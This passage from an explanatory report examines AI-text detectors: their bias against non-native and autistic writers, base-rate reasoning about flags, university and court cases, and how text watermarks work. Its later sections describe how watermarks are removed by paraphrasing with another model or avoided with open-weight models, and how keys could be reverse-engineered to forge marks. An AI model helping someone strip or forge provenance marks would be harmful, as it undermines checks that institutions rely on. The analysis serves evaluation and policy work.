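| Fast-DetectGPT | Comparison with alternative wordings | 25.2 | 31.6 |
| LastDE+ | Local changes in token probability | 19.9 | 27.3 |
| Binoculars | Comparison of two models | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| RoBERTa | Trained classifier | 93.1 | 93.9 |
| RADAR | Trained classifier | 88.3 | 86.4 |
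| MAGE | Trained classifier | 16.7 | 7.6 |

Of the other six, three flagged nearly everything, including one that flagged 100%, and three flagged less than 1%.

Much of this range comes from the thresholds. Park and colleagues converted each detector's raw score to a scale from 0 to 1 and flagged anything above 0.5. For the log-likelihood detector, 0.5 corresponds to a log perplexity of 5, or a perplexity of about 148. Ordinary English is much more predictable, and the manuscripts' average score corresponds to a log perplexity of about 3, so this threshold would flag almost any fluent text, whoever wrote it. For Fast-DetectGPT, the cut-off was a raw score of zero, close to where its developers found human text usually scores. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the absolute rates depend on such choices. Their paper also gives two different rates for some detectors over the same years, such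 as 88.3% and 75.8% for RADAR.

Changes between versions are more informative because each document is compared with itself. The same edits made MAGE less likely to flag a manuscript, and Fast-DetectGPT and LastDE+ more likely to. Heavier editing produced larger shifts, with MAGE's average score falling by 0.03 among the least-edited fifth of documents and by 0.21 among the most-edited fifth. But editing explained at most 4% of the variation in how far scores moved, and the shift was large enough to matter in practice for only seven of the 13 detectors.

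These results complicate Liang and colleagues' explanation. Most scores from detectors that rely on predictability rose slightly after native speakers edited the writing, but they should have fallen if detectors flagged non-native writing only because it was plain. A likely reason is that language models assign low probability to wrong prepositions and misspelled words, so correcting them makes the text more predictable. A limited vocabulary would then lower perplexity while frequent errors would raise it, and the balance would vary from writer to writer.

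A researcher who pays for human editing, a legitimate service, can therefore face a higher risk of being flagged by one detector and a lower risk by another. The study included no manuscripts by native speakers, so it cannot show whether detectors treat non-native writers worse. It also tested no commercial detectors. Jeong works for Wordvice, which would benefit if journals gave less weight to flags on edited manuscripts.

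### Admissions essays from before ChatGPT

*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* compares how current commercial detectors perform on essays by domestic and international applicants to one American master's program in public policy. Both groups answered the same questions in 250 to 500 words. Among essays submitted from 2020 to 2022, the paper found no evidence of a higher false positive rate for international applicants, or for those who had taken the TOEFL or IELTS.

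GPTZero labeled at least one essay as AI with high confidence for an average of 0.8% of these applicants, and Pangram labeled at least one as AI for 0.3%. A gap like the one in the 2023 study would have been obvious. The essays were private, so the companies are unlikely to have trained their detectors on them. GPTZero provided free access to its software but did not run the analysis.

The test could have missed a smaller gap. Over all six years of data, 1,580 applicants submitted language scores. If half of them applied before ChatGPT, a rate of 0.8% would mean about six people, too few to distinguish that rate from 1.2%. The result appears in a footnote, without separate rates for each group or any indication of whether it holds for "mixed" verdicts. With those included, Pangram flagged at least one essay for 6–12% of applicants in each of the three years. Applicants to a competitive graduate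 program probably also write better English than many students in a first-year composition class.

The finding also doesn't settle the false-positive rate for text that people write now. In 2025 GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69.3% of international applicants and 38.6% of domestic ones. If false positives are still as rare and as evenly spread between the two groups as they were before ChatGPT, nearly all of that difference reflects AI use. But this can't be checked, because nobody knows how the 2025 essays were written.

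Human writing may also have changed. Someone who learns English partly by talking to a chatbot could pick up phrases it uses often, and a test on older essays would not reveal this. Park and colleagues' results are mixed. RoBERTa flagged more of the unedited manuscripts from after 2022 than of the earlier ones (96.4% against 92.7%), while MAGE flagged fewer (10.1% against 21.9%). Some of the later manuscripts may also contain AI text. To measure the current false positive rate, researchers would need new essays that native and non-native writers wrote under supervision, so that their origin is certain.

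### Non-native writing polished with AI

Non-native writers have more reason than others to have a chatbot correct their English, and detectors are least reliable on text corrected this way. Pratama (2025), in *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools*, tested this on 72 journal abstracts published by 2021, half from authors at institutions in five English-speaking countries and half from authors in countries where most people don't speak English. Pratama ran the originals, and versions that ChatGPT and Gemini had rewritten for clarity and readability, through three web tools: GPTZero, ZeroGPT and one called DetectGPT.

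GPTZero flagged none of the original abstracts from either group. ZeroGPT flagged 19% of the native authors' abstracts and 14% of the non-native authors', while DetectGPT flagged 28% and 36%. Each group had only 36 abstracts, so these gaps amount to two and three abstracts and could easily be due to chance.

The difference appeared after AI polishing, when GPTZero scored 25% of abstracts by non-native authors as 100% AI, compared with 11% of those by native authors. Its average scores were 45% and 31%, and a gap that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. The other two tools showed no significant difference. Pratama ran nine such tests across authors, disciplines and language models, so one result at this level is modest evidence.

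Even if the gap is real, it may not mean that GPTZero scores the two groups by different standards. A model asked to improve readability may change more of a non-native author's draft, leaving more AI wording in the polished abstract. Pratama did not measure how much of the text the models changed. Shue, Jairath and Hu (2025), in *Response to “ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and artificial intelligence detection”*, describe a similar experiment with letters to a dermatology journal, in which detectors flagged 75% to 85% of polished letters regardless of the authors' language background.

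A detector that treats everyone's polished text alike can still wrongly flag non-native writers more often. Suppose a university allows AI correction, and its detector flags 30% of corrected essays and no others. If 60% of non-native students and 20% of native students have their essays corrected, the detector will wrongly flag 18% of non-native students and 6% of native students. Emi recommends that teachers tell students exactly how much AI help they may use, and warns that teachers may add to the bias if they suspect non-native students more and so check their work more often.

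### Autistic writers

Some autistic writers say that people and detectors mistake their writing for AI text because it can be formal or formulaic. Chambers and Kelley (2026) tested this claim on about 60,000 Reddit posts in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*. They used a detector that OpenAI released in 2019 to recognize GPT-2's output, and compared posts from 13 communities for autistic people with posts from 12 general communities that have a similar style.

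The detector flagged 1.9% of posts by likely-autistic writers and 1.5% of the others. Because it flagged shorter posts more often, Chambers and Kelley repeated the test on about 33,000 posts, each cut to 300 words, and the rates were 1.7% and 1.2%. The difference is statistically significant but comes to about five extra flags per thousand posts. Low perplexity does not explain the difference, because the likely-autistic group's posts had slightly higher perplexity on average.

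The groups are also imprecise, because autistic people post in general communities and some posters in autism communities are not autistic. This mixing probably makes the measured difference smaller than the true one. However, the posts run up to 2024, so some may be AI-written.

The choice of detector limits the result more. In Park and colleagues' test, a RoBERTa detector that OpenAI also built for GPT-2 flagged 93% of human manuscripts, compared with under 2% of the Reddit posts. Genre can hardly explain a difference that large. It may come from how each team set up the software, including which of its two outputs they read as "AI", so neither figure is a reliable estimate of the detector's error rate.

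There is little public evidence on how current commercial detectors perform on autistic writers' work. GPTZero's November figures show that it flagged none of 1,172 essays by American students with disability support plans, but the company does not report autistic students separately.

### Differences between types of detector

The evidence of bias against non-native writers is strongest for detectors that treat low perplexity (predictable wording) as a sign of AI, as many on sale in early 2023 did. The size of the gap in false positives between native and non-native writers is uncertain because the groups compared were poorly matched, but rewording the essays showed that changing the vocabulary alone could change a detector's verdict. A school that still relies on a free perplexity checker should expect it to flag some honest students for writing plainly.

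Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, which compare probabilities without training on AI writing, are harder to judge. Binoculars almost never flagged the Wordvice manuscripts, while Fast-DetectGPT flagged 25%, in large part because of its low threshold. Neither result shows how often the detectors would have flagged manuscripts by native speakers.

GPTZero and Pangram no longer appear to falsely label unedited essays of a few hundred words as "AI" more often when the writer is not a native English speaker. The admissions study supports this for both detectors, and Pratama's results on original abstracts support it for GPTZero. Nobody has shown the same for "mixed" verdicts, and evidence on shorter texts comes mainly from the detector companies. The two independent experiments on AI-polished writing had conflicting results on whether the writer's language background matters.

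Turnitin's figures for non-native writers come only from Turnitin, and those for Originality.ai's newer versions come only from Originality.ai. An instructor who runs Turnitin on international students' essays is therefore relying on the company's own 2023 test of its product.

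## What a detector's flag proves about one writer

An instructor with a flagged essay needs to know the positive predictive value, which is the chance that a flagged text is AI-written. It can be far lower than the instructor would expect from the detector's small error rates.

### From error rates to one essay

Call the base rate b, the share of AI-written texts that the detector catches d, and the false positive rate f. Among N essays, the detector correctly flags N × b × d and wrongly flags N × (1 − b) × f. Dividing the correct flags by all the flags removes N:

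positive predictive value = (b × d) ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Suppose a university screens 10,000 essays with a detector that catches 90% of AI-written texts and flags 1% of human ones.

| | Base rate 10% | Base rate 2% |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written essays | 1,000 | 200 |
| Correct flags | 900 | 180 |
| Human-written essays | 9,000 | 9,800 |
| False flags | 90 | 98 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 91% | 65% |

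The detector is equally accurate in both columns. At the lower base rate, fewer essays are AI-written, so honest students wrote more than a third of the essays it flags.

The same calculation is simpler with odds. A flag from this detector multiplies the odds that an essay is AI-written by d ÷ f, or 90. With a base rate of 2%, a flag raises the odds from 1:49 to 90:49. University hearings usually require that misconduct be more likely than not, and a flag from this detector would meet that standard whenever the base rate is above about 1.1%.

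Universities rarely know the base rate of AI-written essays. Newton (2025), in *How vulnerable are UK universities to cheating with new GenAI tools?*, estimated from an anonymous survey that 22% of UK undergraduates had cheated with AI in the 2023/24 academic year. If each of them did so on one essay in eight, under 3% of all essays would be affected. By contrast, *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* found that 56% of applicants in the 2025 cycle had submitted at least one essay that GPTZero classed as AI-written. A flag is much more likely to be right among those applicants than in a small seminar where students draft in front of the instructor.

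A better detector makes the base rate matter less. If only 2% of 10,000 essays are AI-written and the detector's false positive rate is one in 10,000, as Pangram claims for its product, the 9,800 human essays produce about one false flag, and over 99% of flags are correct. This applies to unedited text, but the base rate is still a serious concern for "mixed" verdicts and AI-polished text, where false flags are much more common.

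The false positive rate may also differ between groups. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 essays come from students whose prose resembles a model's, and the detector flags 5% of their honest work instead of 1%. If 2% of the essays in each group are AI-written, these students receive 36 correct flags and 98 false ones, so only 27% of their flags are correct. The other 8,000 essays receive 144 correct flags and 78 false ones, so 65% are correct. The first group receives over half of the false flags, although it writes only a fifth of the essays.

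If students in that group also used AI more often, the disparity could be hard to see. At a base rate of 10%, the group would receive 180 correct flags and 90 false ones, so 67% would be correct, about the same as for everyone else. A university that checked only the share of correct flags would miss that the detector still flagged the group's honest writers five times as often as other honest writers.

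An instructor sees only a percentage. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) points out that "98% AI-generated" could mean the probability that AI generated the essay, the probability that the student used AI at some point, or the fraction of the text that looks like AI writing. Turnitin's figure estimates how much of the paper AI wrote, not the positive predictive value, which no detector can calculate without knowing the base rate.

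### Repeated screening

A student might submit 40 essays over a degree. If the detector flags 1% of human texts and its errors are independent, an honest student has a 67% chance (0.99^40) of getting through all 40 without a flag. Among 1,000 honest students, about 330 would be falsely flagged at least once. At a false positive rate of one in 10,000, about four would be.

The errors are unlikely to be independent, though. A detector scores wording, and people keep their vocabulary, sentence length and habits of organization from one essay to the next. Park and colleagues found that editing a manuscript could raise or lower its score even though the author stayed the same, which suggests that false flags depend partly on style. A student whose natural style scores close to the threshold will score close to it on every essay.

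Suppose the detector flags 50 of the 1,000 honest students 15% of the time and the other 950 about 0.26% of the time. The average is still 1%, and the 40,000 essays still produce about 400 false flags. But 300 of those flags go to the same 50 students, about six each, and only around 145 students receive any.

A second flag is then much weaker evidence than it seems. If the detector's errors were independent, an honest student who had been falsely flagged once would have a 1% chance of being flagged again on the next essay. In this example the chance is 11%. A misconduct officer who treats the second flag as confirmation of the first could punish an honest student for writing in a consistent style.

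One such case reached the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), the student ombudsman for England and Wales, which describes it in a case summary, *AI and academic misconduct*. Detection software had flagged an essay by a student with autism, and a panel found misconduct and gave the essay zero. The student appealed, pointing out that the software had also flagged an earlier essay, which the institution had agreed was written without AI. The institution rejected the appeal, but the OIA upheld the student's complaint because the panel had not properly considered the student's evidence. The institution then cleared the student.

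Running several detectors does not solve the problem. Bassett, Bradshaw and colleagues (2026) argue in *Heads we win, tails you lose* that agreement between detectors may only reflect flaws they share. For example, seven detectors all flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays in a 2023 test. Agreement between detectors that work in different ways should count for more, but an instructor usually cannot tell how independent two commercial products are.

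### Why a plagiarism match is stronger evidence

Plagiarism software checks a submission against a database and returns matching passages. A panel can put the essay next to its source, and the student can answer that the passage was a quotation or a stock phrase. Hao (2026) explains in *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* that an AI-generated essay is often an original composition with no close match in any database. The Oxford e-Research Centre's *The question of AI detection* likewise distinguishes comparing a text with something that exists from making a statistical guess based on its patterns.

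Standardized tests are a partial exception. Hao, who works for the testing company ETS, describes a detector called GPTCollider that relies on the test having a small, fixed set of questions. The examiners have language models write a large pool of essays on each question, for example 200, and look for substantial overlap between a candidate's essay and any of them. A match gives the panel a second text to inspect, but coursework has too many questions for examiners to generate the pools in advance.

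Bassett and colleagues compare detectors with medical tests, which also make errors. But a doctor can often follow a positive result with a more definitive test, such as a biopsy, while usually nothing comparable exists for a flagged essay. Even researchers can be unable to explain why text was flagged. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which a detector classed 6.6% of the control group's text as AI-generated. The paper attributes this to some mixture of students using AI anyway, false positives, and students who naturally write like a model, but cannot separate the three.

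A flag from an accurate detector can make AI use much more likely than not, so Bassett and colleagues' conclusion that detector scores cannot meet the "balance of probabilities" standard is mathematically too strong. But calculating that likelihood requires knowing how common AI use is in the class and the false positive rate for writers like this one, and a university seldom knows either. Measured false positive rates also come mostly from essays written before ChatGPT, and may not hold for what students write now.

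A student flagged by a detector is harder placed to respond than one accused of plagiarism, who can dispute a match by pointing to the source. The flagged student cannot find out which sentences would have to change, or why, for the detector to reach another verdict. Running a different detector produces another number that is just as hard to check. Asking a chatbot is even less useful. ABA Journal's *AI detection tools might not be the answer just yet* describes a lawyer, Antony Haynes, who gave ChatGPT seven excerpts from his own pre-pandemic writing. ChatGPT put the chance that AI had written each one at 30% or more.

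### How well people recognize AI writing

Many policies tell instructors to combine a flag with their own judgment. This helps only if their judgment is good, and in most studies it is not much better than guessing.

In the admissions study, five admissions officers rated how likely essays were to be AI-written. GPTZero had classified half of the 100 essays as AI-written. Four officers rated all 100, and one rated 60. Their AUROC was 0.70, where guessing yields 0.5. One officer gave nearly every essay the same rating.

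When an officer leaned toward "AI", GPTZero agreed 68% of the time. Since half of the essays were AI-written, an officer's suspicion roughly doubled the odds that an essay was AI-written, whereas a flag from the detector in the earlier example multiplied those odds by 90. In a class where 10% of the essays are AI-written, only about one in five of the essays such an officer suspected would be AI-written.

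In *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues (2024) studied markers who, unlike these officers, did not know they were looking for AI. In summer 2023 they used 33 fake student accounts at the University of Reading to submit 63 unedited GPT-4 answers to take-home exams in five psychology modules. Markers flagged four sets of short answers and none of the 17 essays, and mentioned AI in only two of the four cases. On average, the AI answers earned grades about half a classification higher than real students' work.

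The Reading experiment could not measure how often markers suspect honest students, because nobody knew which of the 1,134 real submissions involved AI. It also used a model that is now old, and markers have had three years to become familiar with AI prose. But *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 and found little improvement. Accuracy averaged 58% for application statements, manuscripts and essays, compared with the 50% that guessing would usually give.

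Some people do much better. Two raters in one of those studies identified AI-generated application statements with 97% and 99% accuracy. *Beyond Detection* (2026) describes a study of five people who often use language models for writing, whose majority vote was wrong on only one of 300 articles. Recognizing AI text therefore seems to be a skill that people can develop with practice. Universities could test their markers on essays of known origin. Without such a test, a panel can't tell whether a confident marker is also skilled.

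### What universities do with flags

Vanderbilt University switched off Turnitin's AI detector in August 2023. The university's *Guidance on AI Detection and Why We're Disabling Turnitin's AI Detector* (2023) notes that it had submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin in 2022, and that a 1% false positive rate, the company's own figure, would have meant around 750 were wrongly labeled. The university also objected that Turnitin gave no detailed account of how the detector worked.

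The number 750 counts the students who might have had to defend themselves. It does not measure how often a flag would be wrong. Nearly all of the 2022 papers were written before ChatGPT, so almost any flag on them would have been false. If 10% of the papers had been AI-written and the detector had caught 90% of those, it would have produced 6,750 correct flags and 675 false ones. Whether 6,750 correct accusations justify 675 false ones is a judgment about fairness.

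Vanderbilt told instructors to explain their AI rules early, compare suspicious work with the student's earlier writing, look for invented sources, and talk to the student. Bassett and colleagues object to the comparison with earlier writing because students improve, and a suspicious reader may mistake that improvement for cheating. They accept that invented references suggest AI use, and add that submitting them is misconduct whether the student or an AI invented them.

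Baylor University consulted its Honor Council and other bodies, then let its Turnitin detector lapse at the end of 2023 because of doubts about accuracy, according to its *Turnitin AI Expiration*. The University of Sydney's *False flags and broken trust* tells staff that the university must prove a case, and that their instincts and a detector's score alone are not credible evidence.

Other universities have acted on large numbers of flags. *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025) reports that a major Australian university accused about 6,000 students of misconduct in 2024, most often for using AI, and that many had done nothing wrong.

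Markers are often reluctant to make accusations. Newton notes that even those who suspect AI use are not confident about starting a misconduct investigation, and that there is no independent way to check a detector's output. If so, the cases that reach a hearing are probably the ones with the best evidence, and the share that end in a finding is a poor measure of how accurate the original suspicions were.

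Imperial College London's *Academic misconduct cases involving the use of AI* lists four cases in 2023/24, of which two were proven, one was not, and one went back to the department. It lists 14 in 2024/25, of which 12 were proven and two were not. Five of the 12 students received a module mark of zero but could resubmit for credit, three received zero for the whole year, and one faced expulsion. The college does not say how many of these cases began with a detector.

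### Rulings by courts and the ombudsman

The best-known American ruling is *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (2026), from the Nassau County Supreme Court. Orion Newby, a first-year student with autism at Adelphi University in New York, received a zero for a history essay that Turnitin scored as 100% AI-generated. He denied using AI, and his parents ran the essay through two other detectors, which classified it as human-written. The university found him responsible, required him to attend a plagiarism workshop and rejected his appeal. In January 2026 Justice Randy Sue Marber annulled the finding and ordered the university to clear his record.

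Marber based her ruling on an email in which the professor had distanced himself from the outcome and on failures of procedure, without deciding whether Turnitin's detector works. The university had not let Newby bring an adviser and had not considered the other detectors' results, and the official who issued the finding also handled the appeal. Her ruling therefore gives some weight to the parents' two scores, although they were no easier to verify than Turnitin's.

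In a comparable case, the University of Minnesota expelled Haishan Yang, a doctoral student, for using AI on an August 2024 exam, and the state's Court of Appeals upheld the expulsion in February 2026. Brown (2026) reports in *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal* that the hearing panel did not rely on AI-detection evidence. It pointed to irrelevant sources, missing citations and inconsistent testimony, and accepted that the graders could identify AI writing.

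The weakest part of that reasoning is the graders' ability to recognize AI text, since most readers do poorly at this in experiments, although these graders were specialists reading answers in their own field. Yang had a fuller hearing than Newby, with an advocate who questioned witnesses. According to Liebert Cassidy Whitmore's *Federal court upholds university's disciplinary process in AI misconduct case*, the chair stopped the advocate when he tried to generate new ChatGPT answers during the hearing, because the panel did not create new evidence.

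GradPilot's *AI Cheating Lawsuits Tracker* (2026), compiled by a company that sells essay checking, lists six American lawsuits and finds none in which a court ruled a detector itself unlawful. The judges looked at whether the school had followed a fair procedure.

The OIA published five case summaries on AI misconduct in 2025. It upheld two complaints, partly upheld one, rejected one and settled one. Turnitin's detector had prompted at least three of the cases. In one, an international student had to attend a viva, an oral examination on the submitted work, before seeing any of the evidence. The OIA found that the examiners had tested the student's knowledge of the subject but never asked how the student had written the assignment.

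In another case, a panel recorded that an international student had admitted using AI to translate and paraphrase, but the transcript showed that the student had only mentioned looking up synonyms on Google. The OIA also criticized the institution for not considering whether Turnitin's detector might be less reliable for non-native speakers. Aformeziem (2026), in *Catching the wrong students*, takes this criticism as support for research showing that the detector is less reliable for them, but the OIA found only that the institution should have considered the possibility.

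In one case, a detector flagged a postgraduate's essay, which also cited references that did not exist. The student said the false references were recording errors and supplied the real sources and earlier versions of the essay. The institution found against the student without explaining why it was unconvinced by this evidence, but agreed to reconsider after the OIA raised concerns.

The student whose complaint was rejected had left AI use off the form that asked about it, then told examiners in a viva that AI had helped write the dissertation. The OIA let the finding stand. The evidence came from the viva, so the finding did not depend on a detector's accuracy.

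### Screening and the burden of proof

Many universities that keep a detector use it only to decide whom to talk to. The University of Kansas's *Why you should use caution with AI detectors* says the tool provides "information, not an indictment". The argument for this is that instructors without a detector usually rely on hunches, which are much less accurate. The Reading markers missed nearly all the AI-written work, so without screening, students who break the rules on AI are unlikely to be caught, and those who follow them are at a disadvantage.

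Hunches can also do harm that nobody sees. The admissions office in the 2026 study used no detector and had no procedure for suspected AI use. Even so, each AI-written essay was associated with a drop of about 1.5 percentage points in an applicant's chance of admission, after adjustment for other differences. Its officers gave lower marks to essays they thought were AI-written. An applicant they wrongly suspected would never have heard about it, while a student whose instructor calls them in after a flag can at least reply.

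The objection is that the student already has to prove innocence by the time the conversation starts. According to CUNY Graduate Center, CUNY students advise one another online to document their writing process and prepare to explain their work aloud in case an instructor suspects them. The OIA's *Casework note*, however, requires the institution to prove that the student broke the rules, rather than requiring the student to disprove it.

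In practice, some institutions have put the burden of proof on the student. One panel, whose decision the OIA criticized, found against a student partly because the student had not shown that the work was their own. At Adelphi, Newby's professor wrote to him that the system "defaults you as responsible unless you contest the claim again". Neither institution had an official rule that a flag was proof, but the student still lost without evidence to outweigh it.

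A flag can also influence the conversation meant to check it. Bassett and colleagues describe staff who look for typical AI phrases after seeing a score and then treat what they find as confirmation, though the same phrases are common in human writing. They similarly dismiss confessions because a frightened student may admit to something untrue. A confession does not show that detectors are reliable in general, but it is good evidence about that student if it is specific, such as naming the tool and the paragraphs, and not if it is only a "yes" in answer to an accusation.

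Some of these problems have practical remedies. The OIA advises institutions to tell students in writing what they suspect and why, share the detector's report in advance, ask for notes and drafts, and allow for the time that has passed since the student did the work. A panel could also hear from a marker who has not seen the score, so that at least one opinion does not depend on it.

Instructors could hold short conversations with randomly chosen students as well as flagged ones, so that an invitation would not amount to an accusation. In the example with a 2% base rate, the university would already hold 278 conversations, 98 of them with honest students. Adding an equal number at random would double the work, and the staff time may be harder to find than the software.

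## What reliable provenance would require

A detector's score gives a misconduct panel only an argument from style. To settle a dispute over an essay, provenance evidence such as a watermark or a version history would need to meet six requirements:

- It covers all the models that writers use. Otherwise anyone who wants to break the rule can pick a model it misses.
- It survives copying, pasting and editing.
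- Nobody can forge it, either to incriminate an honest writer or to clear a dishonest one.
- Its error rate does not depend on the writer's style, so people who write plainly or in a second language run no extra risk.
- It records how much AI contributed, because most rules let AI correct a text but not draft it.
- It does not expose the private writing of people who have done nothing wrong.

No method in use meets all six requirements. Watermarks, for example, do well on style and privacy but cover only some models. A version history works whatever model the student used, but a patient student can fake one.

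### The green-list watermark

A language model often has several acceptable candidates for the next word and picks among them at random. Watermarking software steers those picks into a pattern that readers cannot see but that a detector can check. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, describe a scheme that takes four steps for each new token:

1. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score.
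2. The software runs the previous token through a hash function, which turns it into a random-looking number that is always the same for the same token.
3. That number determines how the software divides the vocabulary into a green list, containing a share γ of all tokens, and a red list with the rest.
4. The software adds a constant, δ, to the score of every green token, converts the scores into probabilities and picks a token.

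Setting δ = 2 multiplies a green token's odds against a red one by about 7.4. If "grey" and "overcast" were equally likely and only "overcast" is green, the model picks "overcast" 88% of the time. But if the model is 99.9% sure that "Obama" follows "Barack", it will still write "Obama" about 99% of the time even when that word is red. The watermark therefore mostly affects choices between words that would serve about equally well.

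To check a text, a detector repeats steps 2 and 3 for each token and counts how many are green. It needs the hash function and the random number generator, but not the model. A writer who knows nothing of the lists will use green tokens about as often as chance predicts. For a text of T tokens, G of them green:

z = (G − γT) ÷ √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The z-score is the surplus of green tokens over the number expected by chance, divided by the standard deviation of the green-token count in unmarked text. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a threshold of z = 4, which about three unmarked texts in 100,000 would exceed.

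If the green and red lists are the same size (γ = 0.5), a 200-token passage would contain 100 green tokens on average by chance, with a standard deviation of √50, or 7.07. If the detector counts 130, z is 30 ÷ 7.07 = 4.2, and the detector flags the passage. If the student then replaces the second half with their own words, the first half keeps its 65 green tokens, the new half has about 50, and z falls to 15 ÷ 7.07 = 2.1. The table adds two further cases.

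| Text | Tokens | Green | z | Chance of so high a z in unmarked text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage as the model wrote it | 200 | 130 | 4.2 | 1 in 90,000 |
| Second half replaced | 200 | 115 | 2.1 | 1 in 60 |
| Every second token replaced | 200 | 100 | 0 | 1 in 2 |
| Longer essay, second half replaced | 1,600 | 920 | 6.0 | 1 in a billion |

Scattered changes weaken a watermark more than replacing a single block does, because each green list depends on the token before it. When a student changes a word, the detector also uses the wrong list for the next word. Longer texts are easier to detect, so an essay of 1,600 tokens, or about 1,200 words, remains easy to identify even if the student rewrites half of it in one block.

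In a test on 200-token continuations of news articles, with δ = 2, the average text had 159.5 green tokens and the detector caught 98.4% of the texts. Most of the misses were predictable texts, including passages that the model had memorized from human writing. For example, a model can't watermark the end of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" without spoiling the sentence, and a person would write the same words anyway.

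A watermark's false positives come from chance, so non-native writers should be falsely flagged no more often than anyone else. Repetition is an exception. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", it is green every time, so a student who writes "Barack Obama" 30 times in 200 tokens would reach about 115 green tokens without using AI. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting each repeated phrase only once.

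### Watermarks in commercial chatbots

Green lists make a model use some words more often than it otherwise would. In 2022 Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, proposed replacing only the source of randomness and leaving the model's probabilities unchanged. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), Claude's watermark takes this approach. It is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024.

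SynthID-Text picks words by a tournament. In a simplified version with one round, the software draws two candidate words using the model's probabilities. It uses a secret key and the few preceding words to assign every word a 0 or a 1, then outputs the candidate with the higher number. The numbers change with the context, so the method favors no particular word over a long text, but the chosen words have more 1s than would be expected by chance.

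If "grey" and "overcast" are equally likely, the two draws differ half the time, and the winner's value is 1 in 75% of those cases. Across all draws, the winner's average value is 0.625, compared with 0.5 in unmarked text. For a word the model is 99% sure of, the draws differ only about 2% of the time and the average is 0.505, which is almost no signal. The real method runs many rounds for each word. Anthropic notes that the watermark is sparse in factual passages and code, where the model is often nearly sure of the next word.

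OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) announced a different method, textGrain, in October. A watermark uses some of the randomness that makes a model's answers vary. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) explains that OpenAI's method limits how much of that randomness the watermark can use at each word. A lower limit keeps the answers varied but weakens the signal. *TextSeal2* (2026), which proposes a rival scheme, found that textGrain detects the most marked text for a given variety of answers but slows the model down.

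Detection of OpenAI's text watermark depends heavily on passage length and editing, according to the company's own figures. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token ones, with substantially lower rates for mathematics. Kirchenbauer and colleagues had calculated that removing a mark from a long text requires changing at least about a quarter of the tokens, but they assumed a watermark that never uses a red word.

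OpenAI's published detection rates also assume a false positive rate of 1%. At that rate, 75,000 human-written papers would produce 750 false flags, as Vanderbilt feared with Turnitin. The z > 4 threshold would produce two or three. A university could ask for the stricter threshold, but OpenAI's detector would then catch less AI-written text than the published rates suggest.

OpenAI is adding a watermark to ChatGPT's text by default only for users in the EU, so where a student lives affects whether the text is marked. Customers who build on OpenAI's models elsewhere can switch the watermark on. Anthropic marks text worldwide because it has no durable way to limit marking by region. Its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models that now support watermarks, although six older ones may not mark text reliably if a developer changes settings that control how the model picks words.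 Google watermarks Gemini's text with SynthID-Text.

Each company has its own key, so an instructor would need access to each company's detector. Anthropic offers its detector in private preview to organizations such as regulators, fact-checkers and educational institutions, and OpenAI accepts applications from researchers and expert organizations. Checking one essay with five such detectors, each with a 1% false positive rate, would give an honest student a 4.9% chance of at least one false flag. Aaronson told EUobserver that he was "disappointed" by the lack of effective tools for the public (Byrne, 2026, *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*).

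The restrictions also make the companies' claims hard to check. Google and Anthropic say that watermarking does not harm their models' writing, and Google found no significant difference in user ratings when it watermarked part of Gemini's traffic. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) accepts that published research supports these claims but notes that nobody outside either company can currently verify them for the deployed systems.

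### Paraphrasing, open models and forgery

A student can defeat most watermarks by having another model reword the text. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) tested three schemes as potential court evidence. Paraphrasing removed the watermark from every text where the detector had found a green-list mark, and from 58 of the 59 where it had found SynthID's.

These results probably understate how well watermarks work. Before paraphrasing, the detectors found only 30% of the green-list marks and 20% of SynthID's, against the 98.4% that Kirchenbauer and colleagues reported. The test used an open toolkit's version of SynthID rather than Google's own system, and that version wrongly flagged 5.4% of human texts. An independent test that the paper cites had less extreme results. SynthID's detection rate fell to 49.8% after paraphrasing and 23.2% after translation. Even at those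 rates, at least half of the reworded essays would go undetected.

Anthropic argues that if somebody replaces every word, it is debatable whether the text is still AI-generated. That is reasonable when a person does the rewriting. But if a student has a model that doesn't watermark its output rewrite Claude's essay, the student has written nothing, and the new essay has no trace of Claude's watermark key.

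Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer. The schemes above add their pattern while the text is being generated, so that user can skip the step. *OpenStamp* (2026) instead builds the watermark into the model's weights, the numbers that make up the network, and reports that it withstands paraphrasing and further training better than earlier attempts. Its detector does not yet offer statistical guarantees, which a misconduct panel would need in order to know how often the detector is wrong.

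*An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) notes that attackers can reverse-engineer some watermarks and then remove or imitate them. Someone who worked out a green list could plant green words in a classmate's essay. A provider that publishes the key lets everyone check texts but also makes forgery simple. If it keeps the key secret, the student and the panel have to trust the provider's answer.

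*DHMark* (2026) proposes a way around this choice, using cryptography that lets anyone check a mark but only the provider make one. The text contains a short code that points to an entry in a signed registry, which can hold the issuer's identity and a timestamp. This would make forgery much harder, but the provider would have to maintain the registry and decide how much information to include.

### How much of a marked text is AI's work

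A watermark is evidence that a model chose a text's words, but most rules on AI writing concern who did the thinking. If a student drafts an essay in Spanish and has Claude translate it, the whole translation is marked, since Claude chose every English word. If a student takes the whole argument from Claude and writes it up unaided, the essay has no mark. Anthropic says a watermark cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited.

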